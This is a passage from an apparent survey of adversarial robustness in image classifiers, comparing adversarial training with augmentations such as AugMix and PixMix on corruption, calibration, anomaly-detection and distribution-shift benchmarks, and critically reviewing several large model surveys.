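All these networks were trained with new attacks on the training images at every step. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each step takes nine times as much computation as a step of ordinary training. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid most of this computation by preparing the attack in advance.

They first trained a generator network that takes an image and produces a change of at most 0.03 per pixel value, a little under 8/255. They trained it to raise a classifier's loss, and gave the classifier new random weights at every epoch so that the generator could not specialise in one classifier. After ten epochs they froze the generator and used it as an augmentation. Each training image needs only one pass through it, and other augmentations can follow. Their best combination added AugMix, Random Erasing (which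 blanks out a random rectangle) and softened labels.

They tested a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, FGSM from a random start, ten-step PGD, the CW attack and an attack that changes single pixels. They did not report AutoAttack. The training times are for one graphics card:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% | 10 h 43 min |
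| Generator, Random Erasing and AugMix | 92.3% | 54.6% | 48.8% | 6 h 59 min |
| Generator and RandAugment | 91.4% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 2 h 2 min |

The first row shows that something is wrong with the test. The adversarially trained network got 68.0% of images right under ten steps of PGD but 49.0% under a single step, which is the first warning sign on Athalye and colleagues' list. Wang and colleagues point out that the network was trained against the same PGD attack, but that does not explain why one step did more damage than ten. The same sign appears in their CIFAR-100 results, where the full combination had 30.5% accuracy under PGD, 19.5% under FGSM and 13.9% under CW.

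Softened labels add to the doubt. In a separate comparison without the generator, they raised RandAugment's accuracy under FGSM from 6.4% to 43.5%. With softened labels, Random Erasing and AugMix reached 33.6% under PGD, again without adversarial images in training. That is nearly twice the accuracy PixMix kept at a budget of only 2/255. Softened labels either greatly improve robustness or, more probably, make the gradients less useful to these attacks.

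The generator itself seems to help. Adding it to Random Erasing and AugMix, with softened labels in both cases, raised accuracy from 46.9% to 54.6% under FGSM and from 33.6% to 51.2% under PGD. The main results give 48.8% for what appears to be the same combination. Results under a stronger attack are unknown, so the 48.8% cannot be compared with the 57.5% that CutMix and weight averaging reached under AutoAttack.

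## How adversarially trained classifiers do on corruption, calibration and anomaly tests

Adversarial training has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 70%, but an attack score does not show what the training does to a classifier's other properties. To find out, researchers train one network adversarially and another in the ordinary way, and run both through the other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues did this for ImageNet in an appendix to the PixMix paper, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for one network and an ℓ2 budget for another. Higher is better for AUROC, and lower is better for everything else:

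| Measure | Crops and flips only | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | Adversarial, ℓ2 | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 23.9% | 45.5% | 37.2% | 22.6% |
| Mean corruption error | 78.2 | 92.6 | 85.5 | 65.8 |
| Error on ten further corruptions | 61.0% | 68.0% | 64.9% | 44.3% |
| Flip rate | 58.0 | 38.5 | 29.2 | 51.1 |
| Calibration error, clean images | 5.6% | 15.5% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Calibration error, ImageNet-C | 12.0% | 10.2% | 9.7% | 6.3% |
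| Anomaly detection (AUROC) | 79.7% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 85.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, adversarial training "sharply degrades other classifier performance metrics". This holds for clean images, corruptions and anomalies, but both adversarially trained networks gave much steadier predictions than PixMix did. The ℓ∞ network's flip rate fell from 63 to 15 on snow and from 65 to 24 on motion blur, although it rose from 62 to 80 when the brightness changed. Even so, this network misclassified nearly half of the clean images.

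Much of the ℓ∞ network's shortfall on corrupted images comes from its lower accuracy on clean ones. On the ten further corruptions, accuracy fell from 76.1% on clean images to 39.0% for the ordinary network, and from 54.5% to 32.0% for the ℓ∞ network. The ℓ∞ network kept a larger share of its clean accuracy, 59% against 51%, but still made more errors. The table includes only one ℓ∞ budget, 8/255, so we can't tell whether adversarial training always lowers accuracy on corrupted images or whether a smaller budget would have avoided the loss.

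### Noise and blur against fog and contrast

An average over 15 corruptions can hide effects that go in opposite directions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explained many of these effects by spatial frequency, which is how quickly pixel values change across an image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. In a row of eight pixels, the pattern + + + + − − − − has a low frequency and + − + − + − + − has the highest possible. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies because large areas such as sky change slowly, but fine texture and sharp edges need high frequencies.

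The frequency of a corruption is that of the difference between the corrupted image and the original. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph does. Blur mainly removes high frequencies, and fog adds a smooth haze. Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel value towards the image's average. If c is the share of the contrast that remains, the difference is

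−(1 − c) · (image − average)

This is a faded negative of the photograph itself, so it too consists mostly of low frequencies.

Yin and colleagues tested networks on one frequency at a time by adding a single wave pattern to each image. On CIFAR-10 the pattern had an ℓ2 length of 4, more than twice that of the largest change a budget of 8/255 allows. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise made networks far more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest ones. With random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

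The accuracies on corrupted CIFAR-10 images show the same pattern:

| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
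| Average, 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

The low-pass column is the best evidence about what causes these results. Yin and colleagues trained and tested that network on images with the high frequencies removed. Its accuracy rose on noise and blur and fell on fog and contrast, even though its training included no noise or attacks. The opposite filter, which removed only the lowest frequencies, raised an ImageNet network's accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%. Relying on low frequencies is therefore enough to produce this pattern of gains and losses, though adversarial training may also change networks in other ways.

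One experiment went against the theory. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much accuracy, but not low ones, because low frequencies contain most of the picture. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset and architecture as well as its training method.

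The theory also does not imply that filtering out high frequencies works as a defence. Attacks on the adversarially trained network used mostly low frequencies, but attacks on the ordinary network were spread across the whole range. The ordinary network is vulnerable at almost every frequency, so an attacker who can no longer use the high ones can use others. Yin and colleagues say this is why JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, failed as a defence.

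AutoAugment did best on average, even after the researchers removed its brightness and contrast operations to keep the test fair. It also raised adversarial error in the PixMix scorecard, so corruption robustness can improve without an improvement in adversarial robustness.

### Conflicting reports

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images come from the same weakness, so reducing one should reduce the other. They supported this with experiments and a formula that links a network's error rate in noise to the distance of the nearest adversarial example. The public CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues averaged 80.9% accuracy on corrupted images, against 76.3% for an ordinary network. Training on Gaussian noise gave 81.2% and also made the network moderately harder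 to attack.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, used their own benchmark and reached the opposite conclusion, that the two properties are independent. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reported that ℓ∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially on fog and contrast. In 2024, *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* still listed the disagreement as unresolved.

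Whether adversarial robustness and corruption robustness appear related can depend largely on the choice of corruptions. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average accuracy by 13.7 points on the three kinds of noise but lowered it by 8.2 points on snow, fog, brightness and contrast. A benchmark with three noise tests for every five tests of those other corruptions would show almost no average effect, and someone could reasonably call the two properties independent. Ford and colleagues themselves found that, at the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate and the ordinary network 85.7%.

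Whether adversarial training appears to help on corrupted images also depends on the scoring rule. Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network had higher average accuracy on these images than the ordinary network, but a worse mean corruption error, at 108 against 100. They calculated this score by dividing the network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error instead of AlexNet's, which gives most weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. Adversarial training raised the error on brightness from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.6, and lowered it on glass blur from 43.2% to 19.8%, a ratio of 0.46. The eight-point rise on brightness therefore affected the score more than the 23-point fall on glass blur.

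The result can also depend on which ordinary network is used for comparison. On contrast, Ford and colleagues' ordinary network scored 92.2% and Yin and colleagues' scored 82.3%, while both papers give 77.0% for the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training therefore appears to lower the score on this corruption by 15 points in the first paper and 5 in the second. The two papers share authors, and their adversarially trained networks have such similar scores that they are probably the same network, so the papers should not count as two independent confirmations.

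Even the file format affects measured accuracy. The public ImageNet-C images were JPEG-compressed after they were corrupted. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on Gaussian noise against the most severe noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they applied the noise themselves but 10% on the public files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

Ford and colleagues also proposed noise as a quick check on new defences. Several ImageNet defences that had relied on masked gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing, did not improve accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence that moved adversarial examples further from the original images should usually have done so. But the check can reject a sound defence. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues withstands small ℓ∞ changes, yet its accuracy in Gaussian noise was 78.2%, against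 96.9% for an ordinary network. When random specks covered the digits, its accuracy was 27.5%, against 81.4%. The network appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes but not large ones.

### A smaller budget

Most of the negative results come from networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks at the usual budgets. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained their own ResNet-18 networks at a range of budgets. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with adversarial training at 1/255, and 73.8% at 8/255. Adversarial training can look helpful or slightly harmful depending on the budget.

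This is the most direct evidence on cause in the dispute, because the networks shared a design and a dataset. The comparison is imperfect because Kireev and colleagues trained with one-step attacks at small budgets and ten-step attacks at 8/255. They did this because one-step training at large budgets can produce a network that resists FGSM but not PGD. They explain the result by clean accuracy, which falls as the budget grows and eventually lowers accuracy on corrupted images too. If they are right, newer networks may do better. The best CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues has 93.7% clean accuracy after training at 8/255, about six points more than the network in the 2019 papers.

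The best ℓ2 budget for corruptions was 0.1, which gave 83.4% accuracy on corrupted images. Typical corruptions move an image about ten times as far, so adversarial training evidently helped well beyond the distance it trained for, which it does not do against attacks. Accuracy on fog and contrast fell under every simple method that Kireev and colleagues compared, including adversarial training. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with a tenth of the classes, the gains nearly disappeared, with accuracy on corrupted images rising from 47.5% to 47.7% under ℓ∞ training and 48.4% under ℓ2 training.

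Kireev and colleagues also asked why adversarial training should beat random noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on 3,072 pixel values nearly always has a length close to

0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.8

A network trained only on such noisy images never sees one much nearer to the original. Its loss was lowest at almost exactly the training noise level and higher for weaker or stronger noise. Adversarial training did not have this problem. A simple remedy for noise training is to leave half of the images clean. The best version with this mixture reached 85.0%, compared with 80.5% when every image was noisy. That is higher than the adversarial result, but the test also includes noise, so the comparison favours noise training.

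### Calibration

In the ImageNet table in the PixMix appendix, ℓ∞ adversarial training nearly tripled calibration error on clean images and slightly reduced it on corrupted ones. A general drop in confidence could explain this. Suppose an ordinary network assigns 80% confidence to every prediction and is right on 78% of clean images and 60% of corrupted ones. Its calibration gaps are 2 and 20 points. If an adversarially trained network assigns 55% confidence to every prediction and is right on 70% and 50%, its gaps are 15 and 5 points. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether their networks were overconfident or underconfident, so this explanation is a guess.

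Kireev and colleagues measured expected calibration error on corrupted images only:

| Training | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 10.8% | 12.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 10.5% | 9.4% |

On CIFAR-10, calibration error kept falling as the perturbation budget grew, even after accuracy had begun to drop. Kireev and colleagues expected this, since even a useless classifier can be well calibrated if its confidence is low enough. But lower confidence doesn't fully explain the improvement at 1/255. When they rescaled each network's logits by a single number, a standard correction for general overconfidence, the adversarially trained network still had the lower error, 6.7% against 11.3%. The improvement doesn't always carry over to other datasets, as ℓ∞ training made calibration worse on ImageNet-100. PixMix improved calibration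 on both clean and corrupted ImageNet images without reducing accuracy, so adversarial training is a poor choice for anyone who only wants better calibration.

### Anomaly detectors, with and without an attacker

The fall in AUROC from 79.7% to 69.8% could have the same cause as the clean calibration error. A detector that treats low confidence as a sign of an anomaly works badly if the network is also unsure about ordinary images. The ℓ2 network lost less than a point of AUROC even though its clean error rose by 13 points, so higher clean error does not always make detection much worse. Chun and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network also got worse at detecting anomalies, as the ℓ∞ network did.

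Nobody had altered the anomalies in these tests to deceive the detector. An attacker could use PGD with a different goal, which is to raise the network's highest confidence instead of its loss:

maximise, over changes δ within the budget, the largest confidence pᵢ(x + δ)

A classifier might give 40% confidence to a photograph of a brick texture and about 90% to most ordinary images. If an attack raises the 40% to 99%, the detector ranks the texture as more normal than most ordinary images. An attacker who managed this for every anomaly could push AUROC far below 50%. An attacker can also lower the confidence on ordinary images until the detector wrongly flags them as anomalies.

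Standard adversarial training does not directly protect an anomaly detector from attack, because its loss covers only altered images from the training classes. The loss does not limit the network's confidence on altered versions of other images, such as a brick texture. PixMix's 85.7% does not measure detection under attack either, since Hendrycks and colleagues tested PGD only on the classifier.

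Detectors that look for adversarial examples, rather than unfamiliar objects, have a poor record against attackers. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of them in a 2017 paper. Yin and colleagues attribute many false claims of successful detection to the fact that the statistics of adversarial changes depend on how the attacker makes them. A detector fitted to one attack may therefore miss another.

### Adversarial training with AugMix

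AugMix, which helps with many corruptions, can be combined with adversarial training, which helps with attacks. Kireev and colleagues did this with a variant of adversarial training that changes the network's intermediate values instead of the pixels. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 84.1% with the adversarial part alone, 86.6% with AugMix alone and 88.5% with both. Compared with AugMix alone, the combination lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points and reduced calibration error on corrupted images from 6.9% to 4.5%. When AugMix included its consistency loss, adding the adversarial part raised accuracy on corrupted images from 88.6% to 89.6%. These networks were trained with perturbation budgets chosen for corruptions, so the gains do not carry over to a network that must also withstand attacks at 8/255.

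Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, tried the larger budget as part of a broader theory. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, and the minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Yoo and Yoon argue that a small change δ to an image has the same effect on the output as some small change Δ to the weights:

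f(x + δ; θ) = f(x; θ + Δ)

A network with low loss on all images close to the training images should be at a flat minimum, and earlier work links flat minima to fewer errors on altered data. On this view, an augmentation helps if it often produces images very close to the originals. Adversarial training covers only a small region around the training images, which is enough for attacks within the budget but not for fog or heavy blur. AugMix should extend that region.

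They trained networks with neither method, with each one and with both, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. These are the CIFAR-10 error rates:

| Training | Corruptions | PGD, ℓ2 = 0.5 | PGD, ℓ∞ = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.5% | 77.7% | 98.5% |
| Adversarial | 24.1% | 69.2% | 94.6% |
| AugMix | 15.2% | 70.7% | 99.6% |
| Both | 15.4% | 62.9% | 98.4% |

When AugMix and adversarial training were combined, the entire gain on corruptions came from AugMix. Under the ℓ2 attack, the combined gain was nearly the sum of the two separate gains. Under the ℓ∞ attack, adding AugMix removed almost all of the small benefit of adversarial training.

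The last result is weak evidence about AugMix because the network had little robustness to lose. Yoo and Yoon trained it with a single FGSM step at 8/255, the setting that Kireev and colleagues avoided, and its robust accuracy was only 5.5%. Training with PGD usually gives about 50%. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also combined AugMix with adversarial training in 2025, and got their most robust medical classifiers that way.

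The results in the ℓ∞ column are also a problem for the theory. Adding AugMix to adversarial training made the minimum flatter on all three of Yoo and Yoon's measures, yet the error under attack rose from 94.6% to 98.4%. One likely reason is that AugMix doesn't meet an assumption of their proof, that the augmentation produces images in every direction around the original. Their experiments measured how close the augmented images were to the original, but not in which directions they lay. AugMix builds its images from a short list of operations such as rotations and colour changes, which leave out most of the pixel-by-pixel patterns available to an attacker.

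## Surveys of hundreds of finished classifiers

A training experiment usually compares a handful of networks. Some researchers instead collect dozens or hundreds of classifiers, most of which already exist, run the same tests on all of them and look for scores that rise and fall together. This can show whether robust accuracy provides information that clean accuracy doesn't. But the networks differ in design, training data and age, so the result can depend on which ones the researchers choose.

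### Ranking models by safety and by ability

If a safety score rises whenever classifiers get better at their ordinary job, ordinary progress can pass for progress in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, named their paper after this mistake and proposed a test for it. For each benchmark, they ranked a set of models by safety score and by general ability, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders:

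1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Identical orders give 100%, opposite orders give −100%, and unrelated orders give roughly zero. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low, and note for comparison that maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. They measured the ability of language models with a combination of twelve benchmarks, and that of image classifiers with clean accuracy on ImageNet.

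These are the results for image classifiers, with every score arranged so that higher means safer:

| Safety score | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 | −41.8% |
| Calibration by Brier score | 98.5% |
| Calibration by RMS calibration error | 15.2% |

ImageNet-A is a fixed set of unaltered photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 got wrong. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that networks less accurate than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. The set had become a sensitive measure of how much later networks had improved on the ResNet-50. PGD doesn't become outdated in this way, because it searches for new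 mistakes in each network.

The two calibration scores can give different results because the Brier score measures more than calibration. It is the average squared difference between a network's confidences and the true labels, which combines calibration error with the average of a(1 − a), where a is the share of correct answers at each level of confidence. Suppose one network is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the a(1 − a) term is 0.21 for one and 0.09 for the other, so the more accurate network gets the better Brier score. RMS calibration error leaves this term out. The PixMix scorecard uses RMS error, and the 15.2% supports that choice, though Hendrycks is an author of both papers.

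The −41.8% correlation means that the more accurate models tended to do worse under attack. Ren and colleagues class it as low, but with 63 models, chance alone would rarely produce a value this far from zero. All 63 were adversarially trained, so the figure describes trade-offs within that group and not the difference between robust and ordinary networks.

Differences in the perturbation budget used for training can produce this kind of trade-off on their own. Suppose someone trains the same network with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Clean accuracy normally falls at each step while accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rises, which gives a correlation of −100%. A sample with many such groups of networks would show a negative correlation even if better designs improved both scores.

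Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with accuracy doesn't make a benchmark good. A score decided by coin tosses would also have a correlation near zero. The vision results support keeping PGD accuracy as a separate measure, since ImageNet accuracy cannot replace it, but showing that PGD accuracy measures something worth knowing requires other evidence.

### The clean accuracy that robust models give up

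Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy, but rarely the clean accuracy that ordinary training would have given. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, supplies that missing figure for 186 robust models from the *RobustBench* leaderboards. It subtracts the clean accuracy of an ordinary "vanilla" model from that of the robust one, using several choices of ordinary model. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points:

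| Leaderboard | Models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the median | Against the best of the same year | Against the same or a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −11.9 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −29.4 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −17.8 | −8.5 |

The last column is the fairest estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unperturbed images. The best ordinary model may be far larger than the robust one or a different kind of network, so comparing those two also measures differences unrelated to adversarial training. Matching models by year helps little, because the best ordinary CIFAR-10 result has been 99.5% since 2020. *VanillaBench* also tried to exclude ordinary models that used extra training data, but the best scores did not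 change on any of the four leaderboards, which suggests that the filter missed some of those models.

The matching is still rough, because 94 of the 184 matched robust models are compared with a stand-in. Nobody had published an ordinary result for their exact design. For example, a Wide ResNet-40-8 stands in for the much larger Wide ResNet-70-16. With exact matches only, the average gaps range from −4.0 to −14.0 points. On CIFAR-100 the gap shrinks from 17.5 to 14.0 points, but only ten models remain, so dropping the others may explain the change.

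Even an exact match doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Many of the robust CIFAR models were trained on extra or generated images, which raise clean accuracy, while their ordinary counterparts often come from older papers with simpler training. Both differences make the loss of clean accuracy look smaller than it would be if the two networks had the same data and training schedule. Several figure captions in *VanillaBench* contradict the rest of the paper. One gives the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 64%, but the text gives 75.28% for MeanSparse, the most robust model listed.

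In the same leaderboard data, robustness and clean accuracy rise together. The ten most robust models on each leaderboard have higher clean accuracy than the average entry: 93.7% versus 87.5% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 74.9% versus 66.6% on CIFAR-100, and 77.9% versus 73.1% on ImageNet. Ren and colleagues found the opposite in their 63 models, so the sign of the correlation can change with the sample.

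The two findings are compatible. Newer entries tend to have better designs, larger networks and more training images, which improve both scores. When all of those are held fixed, training against larger attacks improves one score and lowers the other. A correlation across models can help someone predict how an unfamiliar model of the same kind will score, but not how adversarial training will change a particular network. The matched comparisons are much better evidence for that.

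### Nine measures on 326 networks

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) made both kinds of comparison in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine measures, including robustness to attacks, corruptions and unfamiliar styles such as sketches. They also measured how well calibrated the classifiers are, how evenly their accuracy and confidence are spread across classes, and how often they classify an object by its shape when its texture belongs to another class (shape bias). They left out anomaly detection because the result depends on the detector as well as the classifier.

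Their adversarial score combines FGSM and ten-step PGD, both at 8/255. They divided the accuracy under each attack by clean accuracy and took the geometric mean:

√( (FGSM accuracy / clean accuracy) × (PGD accuracy / clean accuracy) )

A network that keeps 36% of its accuracy under FGSM and 4% under PGD scores 0.12, which is also the average score of the ordinary networks in the table below. A score of 0.12 therefore does not mean that 12% of correct answers survive a strong attack.

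For 11 network designs, Hesse and colleagues could compare an adversarially trained version with an ordinary one:

| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial score | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Share of accuracy kept on corrupted images | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Share of accuracy kept on unfamiliar styles | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |
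| Class balance | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The loss of eight points of clean accuracy is close to the 8.5 points in *VanillaBench*. The other large change is in shape bias. Hesse and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also improves robustness to unfamiliar styles, but the gain from 0.60 to 0.63 is not significant even by their most lenient test. The gain is also only in the share of clean accuracy that the networks keep on those styles. Multiplying that share by clean accuracy gives roughly 49% of images classified correctly for the ordinary networks and 47% for the robust ones.

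Across all 326 networks, adversarial robustness and clean accuracy were positively correlated, even though adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by eight points in the matched pairs. The correlation alone could therefore mislead a reader about the effect of adversarial training.

Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to corruptions, robustness to unfamiliar styles, or calibration. For the first two, opposite trends in different types of network can cancel out in the overall figure. Among convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, those that did better under attack tended to do worse on corruptions and unfamiliar styles, but among transformers they tended to do better. The negative trend disappeared among convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with more classes.

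They also compared 19 ordinary networks with versions trained by three modern recipes, which combine data augmentation, newer optimisers and a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. None of the recipes includes adversarial training, but the adversarial score rose from 0.12 to 0.32 with 100 epochs of training, 0.41 with 300 and 0.47 with 600, close to the adversarially trained group's 0.52.

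If this held under stronger attacks, it would be a far larger gain than any augmentation in the PixMix scorecard achieved. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipes move the decision boundaries further from the images. They also report that AutoAttack leads to very similar conclusions across their study, which supports the result. But the attacks in the main score maximise cross-entropy, whereas these recipes train with a different loss, and softened labels and mixed images have produced misleading scores under similar attacks before. The share of accuracy kept on corrupted images also fell from 0.50 to 0.06, a drop large enough that an error in the test should be ruled out. A tailored attack on a few of the 19 networks would show how much of the gain is real.

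Hesse and colleagues combined the nine measures into one ranking, the QUBA score. A model's score is the weighted mean of its results, each converted to the number of standard deviations above or below the average model. By default, adversarial robustness gets one eighteenth of the total weight. None of the five top-ranked models had an adversarial robustness score above 0.28, and the top model's was 0.21. Users can change the weights, but the separate adversarial robustness score is more useful to anyone worried about attacks.

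### Robustness on new photographs

Taori and colleagues asked whether resistance to corruptions and attacks, which both alter existing images, carries over to unaltered photographs from a new source. They ran 204 ImageNet models through 213 test conditions. One of the main tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that some of the same researchers had helped collect earlier by repeating the procedure for the original ImageNet test set.

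More accurate networks usually do better on new photographs too, with or without a special method for robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, β, that predicts accuracy on the new test from accuracy on the standard one, using only ordinary networks. A model's effective robustness is how far it lands above the curve:

ρ = accuracy on the new test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

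This alone can be flattering, because a method may lower both accuracies and still leave the network above the curve. They added relative robustness, which compares a network with its own ordinary version:

τ = accuracy on the new test with the method − accuracy on the new test without it

Suppose an ordinary network has 76% accuracy on the standard test and 64% on the new one, and adversarial training lowers these to 60% and 52%. If ordinary networks that score 60% on the standard test usually score 46% on the new one, the adversarially trained network has an effective robustness of +6 points. Its relative robustness is −12 points, so a user who cares about the new photographs would do better with the ordinary network.

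The results on video were similar. Taori and colleagues used sets of neighbouring frames that look almost the same to people, and scored each model on the frame it handled worst in each set. On the two video datasets, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points in effective robustness. For the ResNet-50 models among them, relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points. These models were steadier from frame to frame, which is consistent with the flip rates in the PixMix appendix, but they started from lower accuracy.

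There was no sign of a benefit on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness on the new photographs had a linear correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks and 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions. The attacks were PGD with small budgets, up to 2/255 under ℓ∞. Only training on much more data helped on several kinds of new photographs, and the gains were small and inconsistent. The best such model reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

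Some results on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, are exceptions. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 on it. AugMix combined with DeepAugment, which makes new training images by distorting the internal workings of an image-processing network, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Robustness carries over to only some kinds of new images, so an average over many sources would hide these cases.

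Taori and colleagues worried that readers would take their results as a reason to stop studying adversarial examples. They described such examples as a security problem whether or not robustness to them predicts how well a classifier handles new photographs.

### Attacks on unfamiliar images

A robust model in use may face an attack on a foggy picture, or a kind of attack absent from its training. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 robust models in both situations. They took 187 from leaderboards and published work and trained the rest themselves. The unfamiliar images were either corrupted or taken from other collections of photographs. The unfamiliar attacks used larger budgets, other norms, colour shifts, small distortions of shape, and changes limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. The tests on unfamiliar images alone required about 80 evaluations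 per model, so they used a faster attack that gave results similar to AutoAttack's.

They then fitted straight lines from robust accuracy on the standard test to robust accuracy in the new conditions, and extended the lines to see what a model with a perfect standard score would achieve:

| | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss on unfamiliar images | 18 points | 20 points | 27 points |
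| Average loss under unfamiliar attacks | 18 points | 42 points | 22 points |
| Predicted ceiling on unfamiliar images | 66% | 71% | 43% |
| Predicted ceiling under unfamiliar attacks | 52% | 35% | 52% |

The lines explain more than 90% of the variation for most kinds of unfamiliar image. Published scores allow a rough check. The 2023 network from Zekai Wang and colleagues had 70.7% robust accuracy on standard CIFAR-10 images and 44.4% on unfamiliar ones, and the least robust model in the paper's main table had 43.3% and 25.3%. A line through these two points reaches about 65% when robust accuracy on standard images is 100%. If robust accuracy on standard images cannot rise above about 90%, as Bartoldson and colleagues estimated, the line reaches only 58%. These ceilings assume that future methods will resemble past ones, so they are more a reason to look for new methods than a forecast.

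Li and colleagues also report that robust accuracy falls most in the most robust models, and infer diminishing returns. Averaged over unfamiliar images and attacks, it fell by 30.6 points for Wang's network and 18.3 points for the least robust model. But both models kept almost the same share of their original robust accuracy, 57% and 58% respectively, so Wang's network lost more points mainly because it started with more.

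On CIFAR-10, the standard score, ℓ∞ robustness, had no visible relation to robustness against small distortions of shape or against one of the two attacks limited by visual similarity. This limits the reach of the standard score more than the average losses do, because no amount of progress on it can be expected to help against those attacks. One ℓp score predicted another much better, even when the norms differed.

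In adversarial training, advanced augmentations gave higher robust accuracy than random crops, both on unfamiliar images and under unfamiliar attacks. On unfamiliar images, however, all of them except TrivialAugment scored lower than the line predicted from their standard scores. Some models trained with AutoAugment also lost an unusually large amount of robust accuracy on noisy images.

Classifiers that did well on corrupted images had no protection against attacks unless they had been adversarially trained against strong ones. CARD-Deck, which led the *RobustBench* corruption ranking, had 83.5% accuracy on unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images but 1.0% robust accuracy on standard ones under attacks at 8/255. A highly ranked model that Kireev and colleagues trained against changes small enough to help with corruptions scored 80.3% and 0.1% on the same measures. A buyer who chose by the corruption ranking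 would get a classifier with almost no resistance to these attacks.

### Robust models and human judgement

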